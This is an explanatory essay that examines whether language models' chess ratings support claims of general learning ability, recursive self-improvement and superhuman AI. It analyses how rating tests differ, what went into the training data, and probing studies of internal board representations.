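# What a language model's chess rating says about self-improvement and superhuman performance

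## What is the argument from a chess rating, and what must be true for it to work?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can play chess by writing moves as text, and some of them play as well as a decent club player. Their makers sell them as general assistants and did not design them for chess, so some people take this skill as a sign that the models might be able to learn anything, and perhaps surpass humans in other fields as chess programs did in chess. Other people conclude from the models' blunders and illegal moves that they do not reason at all. Both groups base their arguments on how well a model plays, which they usually express as a chess rating.

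### Language models, chess engines and ratings

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, the network receives some text and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. An algorithm then changes the values slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Repeating this over much of the public internet produces a network that writes fluently. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and, in recent models, to write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

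Language models can play chess because people record chess games as text. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gives a model the record of a game so far and takes its prediction of the next word as its move. Given a header naming two famous grandmasters and the opening move e4, the model he tested predicted e5, the standard reply. This procedure includes no instruction to win. When Carlini played the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on move two, the model did the same with Black's king. Carlini guesses that it did so because people who play the Bongcloud online tend to have opponents who play it back.

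A chess engine is a program built to play chess, and it works quite differently from a language model. Stockfish, the best known, uses tree search. It works out the legal moves from the current position, the replies to each and the replies to those, and scores the positions at the end of each line. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself, and plays the move with the best outcome. The Spectator called Stockfish the "apotheosis of decades of incremental improvement in one narrow niche", and the best engines are now far stronger than any human. Testers often measure language models against Stockfish set to a weaker level.

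The yardstick gives its answer as an Elo rating, a number defined so that the difference between two players' ratings yields the expected score between them:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's rating minus the player's, and E is the player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Equally rated players each expect 0.5. A player rated 400 points below the opponent expects 1/11, or about 9%. Every 400 points changes the odds by a factor of ten. For an 1,800 player against a 2,850 player, who would be about as good as humans get, d is 1,050 and 10^(1,050/400) is about 422, so E is 1/423, or about 0.2%. That is equivalent to one win or two draws in about 420 games.

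### The argument in five steps

In September 2023, the programmer Grant Slatton reported that a new OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played chess at a rating of around 1,800. It beat a Stockfish level that he put at 1,700, lost respectably to one he put at 2,000, and never tried an illegal move. Slatton had earlier announced that GPT models could not play chess. Carlini, who found that the model could beat him, wrote that readers "should be very surprised" because, until that week, a machine-learning system had to be explicitly designed for games to play chess well, and this one had been designed to write English.

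Surprise is not yet a forecast. To get from Slatton's number to a prediction about AI in general takes several further moves:

1. The model plays chess at rating R, say 1,800.
2. It had no specific training, that is, no training whose data or reward concerned chess.
3. So it must have a general ability to learn.
4. General learners that practise against themselves pass human level, as AlphaZero did. (AlphaZero is the DeepMind program that went from random play to superhuman chess on games against itself.)
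5. So language models can be expected to improve themselves and to become superhuman across many fields.

Different people make different parts of this argument. An early version is Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020), in which the blogger Scott Alexander narrowly beat GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model. He asked how much it meant that a single program could produce verse, folk tunes and chess moves when nobody had built it for any of them, and said he did not know. On Hacker News, the commenter voidspark went as far as step 3, arguing that language models began with translation and a few other language tasks, turned out to have many further abilities, and so already show "a rudimentary form of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind).

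Institutions make a more careful version of the same argument. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* (2025) announced a public arena in which language models play each other at chess and other games, arguing that games give "a robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence". Google acknowledged that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat all of these models, but hoped the models would eventually play at a level beyond anything now possible. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, claims much less. Epoch AI considers the broader significance of chess low, and keeps its puzzle test partly because the test "plausibly measures important aspects of reasoning", such as planning.

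The nearest thing to the whole chain is a comment on a betting page. Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* is a play-money market on whether a language model will beat a grandmaster rated above 2,700 by the end of 2028, with no engine, no game database and no writing of its own engine. Its creator wanted to know whether a general intelligence could play chess "without being created specifically for doing so", and in February 2026 the price stood at 43%. One commenter there started from AlphaZero, which he took to show that a network with little built-in chess knowledge does well at scale. He then pointed to a small language model that plays at about 1,400 and cost about $100 to train. If a tenfold gain in skill is worth 400 points, he reasoned, a laboratory with a million times the budget gets six such gains, or 2,400 points, and lands at 3,800. If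 skill grows only as the 0.3 power of the budget, the gain shrinks to 720 points and the result to about 2,100. Either way he expected general language models to match, within three years, anything measurable that other methods had already achieved. He allowed one way of being wrong, that chess might simply require searching thousands of positions. (The $100 model, it should be said, was one that its developer had trained on chess games, which makes it an odd witness for step 2.)

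People in these debates also use AlphaZero to picture what is coming. The EA Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* proposes using superhuman chess programs to preview superintelligence, though it concludes that superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Commenting on a LessWrong essay about AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it could equally be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, since a simple, off-the-shelf design with a great deal of computing power had beaten all sorts of specialised algorithms. His comment roughly connects steps 3 and 4.

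### Two meanings of self-improvement

The word "self-improvement" changes meaning between steps 4 and 5. AlphaZero raised its own skill at one fixed task. Its network got better at choosing moves, while the training procedure stayed as DeepMind's engineers had written it. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve the methods used to make AI systems, so that progress leads to further progress.

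Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes ordinary self-improvement from recursive self-improvement, in which a system "gets better at getting better". In his account, ordinary self-improvement soon meets diminishing returns. His example is a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and is then applied to itself. The first pass might yield a 20% gain, the second 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero. A truly recursive system would in theory escape this because each version would be a better designer than the one before. Yampolskiy cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues by induction that if an AI can build a slightly more capable AI, and greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next one, then repeating the step often enough produces superintelligence.

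LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the contrast as between a linear succession of gains and an exponential one. For example, a system that starts at 100 and adds 5 each round reaches 600 after a hundred rounds, while one that adds 5% of its current level each round reaches about 13,000. Chess self-play is not an example of the premise Chalmers needs, because a stronger AlphaZero plays better chess but is no better at designing AlphaZeros.

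People who take recursive self-improvement seriously have distinguished it from fast progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, the essay Kokotajlo was commenting on, discussed a Go program that passed human level after three days of self-play. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden runaway rise in an AI's abilities.) Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence that abilities can rise very fast even without recursive self-improvement. He also noted that the program "clearly isn't a general AI" and that Go is a closed system which allows self-play. One can reasonably draw on AlphaZero to infer how fast progress could be, but that is a different inference from step 5.

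The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has changed. According to Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Yudkowsky in 2008 meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on, whereas AI companies now mostly mean AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term for systems "capable of fully building their own successors". HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic says this has not happened yet, although by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Under either definition, the skill that matters is making AI, so chess skill is relevant only if it is a sign of skill at making AI.

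### The sceptics' mirror image

Sceptics also argue from chess, but to the opposite conclusion. Language models play weakly and make illegal moves, even though they were trained on the rules and on more games than any human could read. Since the models have had the information they need, sceptics conclude that they lack the ability to keep track of a position and reason about it. A system that cannot do this in chess, they argue, will not do it in the far messier real world, so forecasts of imminent general AI are too aggressive.

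The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the middle step of this argument to the former world champion Garry Kasparov, in a conversation covered by The Decoder's *Gary Marcus calls the belief in LLM understanding one of the most profound illusions*. Marcus said that models repeat the rules of chess because they imitate text that contains them, but have no real internal sense of what is happening on the board. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), a post signed "jonathan" on a York University site, adds that language models ought to do especially well at chess, because it is a limited and discrete domain with vast training data. Its main evidence is an experiment in which Claude Opus's share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73% once the testers gave it a list of the legal ones. Claude wrote the summary that presents this as a failure to model the board, after some argument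 with the post's author. The LessWrong post *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* extends the reasoning to forecasts. It argues that learning chess takes "deep thinking", as opposed to processing information with insights one already has, and that if models cannot do that, their recent progress has been "dramatically overstated".

The sceptics' argument is logically simpler. *LLM Chess* (2025), which introduces a chess benchmark, starts from the premise that an ideal general reasoner would excel at complex tasks, including chess. Similarly, Karthik Tadepalli tested models on chess because it seemed the ability that better reasoning should most obviously improve. If a general reasoner plays good chess, then a system that plays bad chess is not a general reasoner. But a system can play good chess without being a general reasoner, as Stockfish does. The optimists therefore need step 2, which says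 that a good player *without specific training* must have got its skill from a more general ability. The sceptics' case assumes that the models have had enormous exposure to chess, so the two camps cannot both be right about the training. Both could also be wrong to treat chess as a fair sample of other tasks.

### What each step depends on

Step 1 works only if the model's rating means what a human's rating means. In *A chess game against GPT-4*, Harth (2023) saw the model play reasonably for most of a game and then, on move 31, propose three illegal king moves in a row. He was not sure it made sense to give the model a rating at all. The rating will depend on how a test treats illegal moves and which opponents it uses.

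Step 2 is a claim about what went into the training. Alexander's GPT-2 was not designed for chess, but it could play only because a programmer had trained it on a large collection of games. One of his readers replied that it had been trained on "more games than you will ever see". Whether the same is true of models that were never meant to play depends on what their developers put in the training data and what they rewarded.

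Step 3 depends on whether chess skill correlates with other abilities. Researchers have long studied this in people. For language models, we can compare chess performance with results on other tasks, including tasks the models mastered after someone had made a forecast from their chess performance.

The argument depends most on step 4, which assumes that AlphaZero's success carries over to a different kind of system. The difficulty, as another of Alexander's readers wrote in 2020, is that an algorithm that is trying to win and has some means to improve will get better at winning, while GPT-2 "will always play like the player data it was trained on". A commenter under Harth's post wondered how good GPT-4 would get, and how quickly, if trained by self-play. That depends on what made self-play work for AlphaZero, whether a language model can be given the same thing, and how far a rating of 1,800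 is below the ratings of the best humans.

Step 5 then works only if other fields have an equivalent of a won or lost game, and if improvement at particular tasks extends to the methods people or machines use to build AI. Chess does not supply either condition by itself.

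## How well do language models play chess, and what do their ratings measure?

Step 1 of the argument depends on a rating, and most models have several. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, got a rating of 1,149 in one test that year and 2,201 in another. If both ratings were on the same scale, the gap would be as wide as the one between an 1,800 player and the best humans. A reader who sees only one of them will call the model either a beginner or a strong club player, depending on which it is.

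### The record since 2023

Slatton's figure of 1,800 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct held up fairly well. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist who also tested the model against engines in 2023, put it near 1,750. On ChessBenchLLM, a public leaderboard where language models play engines and each other, it has 1,643 after 118 games, with a 95% interval of 1,545 to 1,741. More than three years after its release, it still has the highest rating there of any model that answers without first writing out its reasoning, probably because of its unusual training data. Its contemporaries did far worse. GPT-4, from the same year, has a rating of 6 and the ordinary gpt-3.5-turbo has −500. (The leaderboard sets no minimum, and only the differences between its ratings mean anything.)

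Google opened Game Arena, where language models play games against each other, in August 2025 on Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions. The Spectator's chess column that month called the chatbots' play "woeful", though most of the games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. Almost all of them began with the Sicilian Defence, presumably because people write about it so much. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says that by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess table, well ahead of the previous generation. Games between models measure their strength only relative to each other, so they can't show how any of them would do against a person.

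The December 2025 paper *LLM Chess* tied its ratings to those of human players. Each model first played 30 games as Black against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. Models that reason before answering won 45% of these games on average. The others won 0.7%, and 72% of their games ended because the model failed to follow instructions, for example by making three invalid attempts in a row. The best models then played Komodo Dragon, an engine with adjustable levels whose makers estimate each level's chess.com rating. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, was rated 758, compared with 611 for an average chess.com user and 2,839 for Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 1,532 on the same project's leaderboard, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,511 (Doroshenko 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*).

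The two widely different ratings of Gemini came next. jonathan's post links the ChessBench benchmark to Benjamin Brumfield, a machine-learning engineer. Claude's July summary of the results, *ChessBench* (2026), puts Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 1,149 and GPT-5.5 second with 1,119, and calls this novice or casual strength. In October, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) rated several general models in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, to compare them with a chess model they had trained at Princeton. They rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2,071 on the scale used by Lichess, a free chess site where the median grandmaster is rated 2,730 in blitz (fast games).

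ChessBenchLLM is the best source for the newest models. In mid-November 2026, its top language model was a version of Gemini 4 called Carbon, rated 2,243. GPT-6 Astra was rated 1,996 and Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1,867, while GPT-6.2 Astra did not yet have a rating. These ratings use the scale for Lichess's slow "classical" games. By the leaderboard's estimate, 2,243 on this scale is equivalent to a rating of about 2,130 from FIDE, the international chess federation.

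This leaderboard is also the best guide to change over time, because it applies one method to old and new models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, is rated 345, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, is rated 1,963 at high reasoning effort. But a newer and generally better model does not always play chess better, at least in this test. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is rated 1,334, while GPT-5.5, released a year later, is rated between 378 and 523, depending on how much it reasons. The later GPT-6 Astra is rated nearly 2,000.

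### How far luck can move a rating

A rating is an estimate from a sample of games, and the samples are small because games are expensive. Bhaskar and colleagues gave each model 32 games. Suppose that a model plays 32 games against opponents of its own strength, and ignore draws. Each game is then like a coin toss, and the standard error of the average score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 32) ≈ 0.088

or about 9 percentage points. Converting this into rating points requires the slope of the Elo curve, which is the rise in expected score E for each extra point of rating R:

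dE/dR = (ln 10 / 400) × E × (1 − E) = 0.00576 × 0.25 ≈ 0.00144

Dividing 0.088 by 0.00144 gives a standard error of about 61 points, so a 95% interval extends about 120 points in each direction. Draws would make both somewhat smaller, because they reduce the variation in scores.

Mismatched opponents make the standard error larger, because a game with a nearly certain result gives little information about a player's rating. Bhaskar and colleagues used eight engine opponents rated from 1,978 to 2,865, with four games against each. A player rated 2,201 should score about 78% against the weakest and 2% against the strongest. Together, the 32 games give a standard error of about 90 points. Over those games, a player rated 2,201 should score about 10.3 points, and one rated 2,071 about 7.5. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol therefore amounts to fewer than three points over 32 games. It is about as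 large as the standard error of the difference, so it is weak evidence on its own that Gemini is the stronger player.

More games would make the ratings more precise, but one game with GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort often cost the Princeton team over $15. Reducing the standard error to 10 points would take about 1,200 games against equal opponents, or about $18,000 for a single model. ChessBenchLLM's ratings are also imprecise. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2,243 is based on 13 games and has an interval of 2,038 to 2,449.

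The gap between 1,149 and 2,201 is more than eleven times the standard error of the Princeton rating. That is too large for chance alone to explain, so most of it must come from how the two tests work.

### Why the same model gets different ratings

One possible reason that ratings differ is the rating pool, the set of opponents against which a rating is computed. The Elo formula determines only the differences between ratings, so someone has to anchor the scale by giving certain opponents a fixed rating. For example, LLM Chess measured a player that moves at random at −122, while ChessBenchLLM assigns the same kind of player 400 because that is the lowest rating Lichess allows. The player is equally bad in both cases, so the 522-point difference comes entirely from the scales. The difference is smaller near the top. ChessBenchLLM estimates that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 2,178 on the Lichess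 classical scale would be about 2,040 on FIDE's. The LLM Chess leaderboard warns against comparing chess.com ratings with FIDE ratings.

Different scales can't be the whole explanation, though, because they would shift all strong models by similar amounts without changing their order. The models rated in more than one test don't fit that pattern.

| Model | LLM Chess, May 2026 | ChessBench, July 2026 | Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026 | ChessBenchLLM, November 2026 |
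|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,511 | 1,149 | 2,201 (high effort) | 2,178 (high), 2,037 (medium) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,532 (medium) | 1,119 | – | 378 (high), 464 (medium) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 2,071 (high) | 1,587 (high), 1,507 (medium) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are nearly equal in two of these tests and more than 1,500 points apart in a third. Gemini's ratings in the two tests on Lichess scales are within 23 points of each other, but GPT-5.6 Sol's differ by almost 500, which is about four standard errors. Some models evidently cope with a particular test setup much better than others. The setup determines what a model sees, whether it gets a list of legal moves, and what happens after an illegal one. Doroshenko lists another figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,869, from a separate chess leaderboard in April.

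**Reasoning budget.** Developers let users choose how much text a model may write to itself before it answers, and for chess this setting can matter more than the choice of model. On ChessBenchLLM, Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 at minimal effort, 649 at low and 1,866 at medium, while Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at medium and 1,963 at high. Bhaskar and colleagues used high effort, but the ChessBench summary gives no setting. A difference in effort could explain most or all of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings of 1,149 and 2,201, but only if ChessBench used well below medium effort, because the model loses only about 140 points between high and medium. More reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.6 Sol does slightly worse at the highest setting than at high, although the intervals overlap.

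The LLM Chess team tested how the information a model receives affects its play, with 30 games per variant against an opponent that moves at random. In the normal setup, a model must request the board and the list of legal moves before moving, and it never sees the earlier moves. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73% in this setup and 97% when the prompt included the board and legal moves. By the Elo formula, that is an improvement of roughly 400 points, though the size is very uncertain with so few games. Removing the legal moves lowered the score of xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 63% to 37%, but o4-mini's only from 95% to 87%.

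Gemini's 2,200 rating probably doesn't depend on a list of legal moves. ChessBenchLLM gives the model the current board, the moves so far, the opponent's last move and the model's own earlier reasoning, but no such list. Gemini 3.1 Pro still names a legal move on its first attempt 99.7% of the time, and its rating there is almost the same as at Princeton.

The leaderboard also casts doubt on the figure sceptics favour, the 8% of Claude Opus's moves that were legal before it was given a list of legal moves. On ChessBenchLLM, every version of Claude Opus makes at least 85% of its moves legally without such a list. The 8% therefore reflects how that experiment presented the game more than whether Claude can work out how the pieces move. However, ChessBenchLLM shows the model the current board on every turn, so its figures don't measure whether a model could keep track of the position from the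 moves alone.

**Illegal moves.** Even rare illegal moves can greatly lower a rating, depending on the penalty. Suppose a model names a legal move 98% of the time, needs 40 moves for a game, and makes errors independently. It would forfeit about 55% of its games if the first illegal move loses, and about 19% if only the second one does. If it may try again each time and loses only by failing twice on the same move, it would forfeit fewer than 2%. Against equal opponents, the strictest rule would lower this model's rating by more than 200 points.

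ChessBenchLLM allows one retry after an illegal move and awards the game to the opponent after a second. According to its game log, Claude Opus 4.6 played two games on 5 March 2026 against a program that plays random moves. Claude won one by checkmate in 19 moves and forfeited the other after 16. The random program has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games on the leaderboard. Since random moves hardly ever produce checkmate, most of those wins must be forfeits.

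The ChessBench summary reports a measure called coherence, which is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without any illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.81. With 40 moves per game, one illegal move in 200 is enough to produce a score that low. ChessBench and ChessBenchLLM seem to give similar rates of illegal moves for Gemini, but different estimates of how well it plays.

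Forfeits lower a rating most when the opponents are weak. A coherence of 0.81 means that at most 19% of Gemini's games contained an illegal move. If it forfeited all of those and won every other game, it would score 81%, and the Elo formula would place it 252 points above its opponents, however weak they were. Against opponents with an average rating of 900, its rating would be about 1,150, even if it played well enough to beat masters in the games it finished. The ChessBench summary does not list the opponents, so this is only one possible way that the same underlying play could have produced the low rating.

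Something similar appears to have happened to o3 in LLM Chess. The model scored 72% against a Dragon level rated 750, which by itself suggests a rating above 900, and 3% against a level rated 1,375. Both results are better than its overall rating of 758 predicts. For 758 to be the best fit, o3 must have done worse than expected against the four levels below 750. People don't usually lose rating by underperforming against weaker opponents. Part of the reason may be that the testers counted games with timeouts and other technical failures in these matches.

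For Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort, 2,200 on the Lichess scale is therefore better supported than 1,149. Two groups arrived at 2,200 using different opponents and procedures, and both named the engines that anchor their scales. The summary that reports 1,149 gives neither the opponents nor the reasoning effort. A strict test, in which a model loses for making an illegal move, produces a rating that mixes how well the model chooses moves with how reliably it avoids illegal ones. That rule is reasonable for a tournament, since competent humans don't make illegal moves, but anyone using the rating to argue about learning or reasoning usually needs to know which of the two abilities is low.

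### Puzzles instead of games

Testing a model on single positions avoids opponents, anchors and forfeits. Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles contains 100 positions, generated by computer so that no model could have seen them. A program plays the first six moves for each side at random. Stockfish, set to a randomly chosen strength, then plays out the game, and full-strength Stockfish searches the game for positions where the weaker version missed the single best move. The program throws out positions where the best move simply captures an undefended piece or one worth more than the capturing piece. About five games yield one usable puzzle.

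The model receives each position as a line of text that gives the location of every piece. It may write up to a million tokens (pieces of text) before submitting a move. A move earns credit only if it matches Stockfish's, so a decent second choice earns none.

Epoch AI also gave five people 20 puzzles each. They worked alone, without an engine.

| Player | Rating | Correct | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
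| A | 2,400 | 75% | 2.0 |
| B | 2,035 | 75% | – |
| C | 2,265 | 50% | 3.2 |
| D | 1,700 | 47% | 6.5 |
| E | 2,000 (chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 |

The other four ratings come from the US Chess Federation. Player D's score is out of 19 because D accidentally saw an engine's answer to one puzzle. The players' scores follow their ratings only loosely. Player B scored the same as someone rated 365 points higher and outscored someone rated 230 points higher. With 20 puzzles, the standard error of a score is about 10 percentage points, so some of this mismatch is chance. Still, inferring a rating from a puzzle score would be unwise.

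When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%, roughly level with the weakest of the five people. That comparison slightly favors the models, because the people were given harder puzzles than average, on which the models' mean score was 5.4 points lower than on the full set. The December figure is also out of date, since the ten highest-rated language-model entries on ChessBenchLLM all belong to models released in 2026.

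Puzzle scores still depend on how the test is set up, as this test's history shows. Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, found in October 2026 that several versions of Claude often used up their token allowance without submitting an answer, which counted as a wrong answer. Version 2, released on 14 October, prompts a model to continue if it stops early and requires an immediate answer when the allowance runs out. It also compares moves directly, whereas version 1 used a language model to extract and judge the answers. Epoch AI re-ran every model it could and found broadly similar scores, but they differed enough that it stopped displaying the old ones.

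Results also depend on how moves are scored. Bhaskar and colleagues gave models 1,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess and counted a move as acceptable unless it reduced the expected score by 10 percentage points or more compared with Stockfish's choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro found an acceptable first move in 82.5% of the puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol in 81.9%. Gemini played the complete line without a mistake in 66.9% of the puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol in 65.1%. In ordinary positions from human games, 11% of Gemini's first moves were mistakes. At that rate, a player will make several mistakes in a long game, which fits a rating of 2,200 better than one near grandmaster level.

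### What a rating has to come with

Readers need to know several things before inferring anything from a chess rating: the exact model and its reasoning effort, the opponents and their rating scale, the number of games or an uncertainty interval, what the model saw on each turn, and the penalty for an illegal move. Testers should also report how many games ended in forfeits and, ideally, a second rating that excludes those games. The second rating would settle much of the argument about Gemini, because it would show whether the model chooses bad moves or chooses good moves and occasionally makes an illegal one.

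A properly labelled rating for late 2026 would include its margin of error and test conditions. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon plays at about 2,240 on the Lichess classical scale, give or take 200 points, at medium effort and with the board and earlier moves in view. That estimate comes from 13 games against engines and other language models, with one retry after an illegal move. ChessBenchLLM's operator predicts that language models would do worse against humans than their ratings suggest, because humans are better at finding a systematic weakness and exploiting it repeatedly.

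## Did the models learn chess without specific training?

GPT-4 did not learn chess without specific training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper OpenAI researchers published in December 2023, uses chess puzzles as one test of whether a weak AI model can teach a stronger one. An appendix on how the researchers prepared the puzzles states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The games were lists of moves in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual text format for chess records, and OpenAI had kept only those whose players were rated 1,800 or higher.

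OpenAI may well not have been trying to build a chess player, but step 2 requires that the models had no chess training for any purpose. A model trained on a large collection of good games has an obvious source of skill other than a general ability to learn. The filter weakens the argument further because games on the web don't come sorted by strength, so someone at OpenAI must have decided to include good games and leave out bad ones.

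In OpenAI's experiments, larger models in the GPT-4 family solved more chess puzzles than smaller ones before any training on puzzles. The researchers called this a strong baseline because the models had already trained on chess games. When they trained large models on the answers of much weaker ones, some ended up worse than models of the same size with no puzzle training.

The disclosure doesn't cover gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which Slatton rated at 1,800, or anything OpenAI released later. The match between that rating and the 1,800 filter is probably a coincidence. The filter set a minimum, so the average player in the data was above 1,800, and the two numbers come from different rating pools.

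The LessWrong post *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* gives indirect evidence about other OpenAI models. It reports that when davinci-002 receives only the marker that separates documents, it writes a chess game 4% of the time, and the smaller babbage-002 does so 1% of the time. Given only this marker, such a model produces roughly the mix of documents it trained on. Because chess games are short, the post's guess is that they made up perhaps 1% of the training text, or less. It adds that OpenAI might have included extra chess late in training. Even 1% of a trillion-token training set would amount to 20 million games of 500 tokens each.

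### Why one model played and the others didn't

In November 2024, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish at its lowest setting. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), Dynomight used the same prompt for every model, asking it to be a chess grandmaster, use standard notation and choose its next move. All the models played terribly except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was by then more than a year old.

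Dynomight restricted the open models' output to legal moves. OpenAI's service didn't allow this, so its models got up to ten attempts, after which Dynomight picked a legal move at random. Forcing legal moves may have made the test unfair, as one Hackaday reader thought, but it can't explain why an OpenAI model did best, because the open models got the stricter enforcement and still lost.

Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, lists the four explanations that Dynomight considered:

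- Large base models, which have had only pretraining, can play chess, but the later training to follow instructions destroys the ability.
- gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct trained on more chess games than the others.
- Some transformer designs suit chess better than others. (The transformer is the type of neural network behind all these models.)
- Different kinds of training data compete with each other, so the mixture matters.

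The idea that instruction training destroys chess skill was doubtful from the start. If it were right, other companies' base models should have played much better than the chat models built from them, but Dynomight found no comparable gap between them.

A week later Dynomight published a follow-up, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) summarised in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. With enough work on the prompt, the chat model GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two changes that helped most were giving GPT-4o three examples of an input with a valid move as the answer, and having it repeat all the previous moves of the game before adding its own.

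Three examples are too few to teach anyone chess, so GPT-4o must have had the skill already, and the examples showed it what kind of answer to produce. Repeating the moves probably worked for a related reason. GPT-4's pretraining data contained chess games as unbroken lists of moves, which look nothing like a request in a chat window. When GPT-4o writes out the whole game first, the next move again comes at the end of a list of moves. GPT-4o played worse when given a list of the legal moves, though such a list would help most human beginners.

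Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of the task, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing. Format again mattered when other experimenters fine-tuned the ordinary gpt-3.5-turbo on chess. They got much better results presenting the game as one block of moves than splitting it into alternating chat messages.

Instruction training seems to hide chess skill without destroying it. Of the four explanations, a difference in chess data has held up best, since it also explains why every other company's models failed at the time, base and chat alike. Willison pointed to OpenAI's disclosure as the reason. The results can be explained without a special network design. Competition between kinds of data remains possible, but it's hard to separate from the amount of chess data, because both concern chess's share of the training.

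All of this applies to models that answer without reasoning first. The strongest language models at chess now reason before they move, and several come from Google, so OpenAI's data can no longer fully explain how well language models play.

### Copying games or keeping track of a board

A model trained on chess games hasn't necessarily memorised them. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^43 possible chess positions, and most games reach a new one within a couple of dozen moves. Carlini played a few dozen games against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that led to positions which, he says, had never occurred online. The model still played remarkably well, so it can't have been copying its moves from memorised games.

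The best evidence on what happens instead comes from much smaller models. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million Lichess games. The training included neither the rules nor a description of the board. The larger network, with 50 million adjustable values, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest level of Stockfish, which Karvonen rates at roughly 1,300. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

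Karvonen then looked for the board inside the network using a linear probe, a very simple program that tries to read one fact from a network's internal activity. At each layer, Karvonen's networks represent the game so far as 512 numbers. For a given square, the probe calculates

P = softmax(A × W)

where A is the list of 512 numbers and W is a table of weights with 512 rows and 13 columns. There is one column for an empty square and one for each of the twelve kinds of piece, six white and six black. Multiplying A by W gives 13 scores, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. Karvonen adjusted the weights on 10,000 games and tested the probes on 10,000 others.

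The result is informative because the probe is so simple. Working out a position from a list of moves takes many steps, which a single weighted sum can't do, so if the probe succeeds, the network must already have worked out the position. The best probes correctly identified the contents of a square 99.6% of the time. On an untrained network with random values, they were right 74.7% of the time, but always guessing "empty" would be right at least half the time, because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty.

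A probe might still find information that a network contains but never uses. To check this, Karvonen edited the network's activity to remove a piece from its internal board, leaving the written game unchanged. The edit raised the share of next moves that were legal on the altered board from about 41% to 92%.

Another set of probes classified players as rated below 1,550 or above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for probes of the untrained network. This makes sense for a system that learns to predict a particular player's next move, since weak and strong players make different moves. It also fits the Bongcloud game, in which the reply to a joke opening was also a joke.

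Karvonen's experiment refutes the cruder sceptics, who think imitation can only produce scraps of remembered games, but it doesn't support step 2. These networks learned to track the board because they trained on 16 million chess games, and almost nothing else helps as much in predicting the next move. Imitation can lead to real understanding of one subject without any general ability to learn others.

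### Positions nobody has played

If a model has learned the rules of chess, it should be able to apply them to a position unlike any in its training. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested this on 1,500 positions in three groups of 500. The first group contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Positions in the second group came from playing ten random moves for each side, and those in the third came from placing the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random.

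They measured each answer in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, by how much it worsened the player's position according to Stockfish. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave the full 1,000 for an illegal move. These are the results for two recent models at their lowest reasoning settings:

| Position | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
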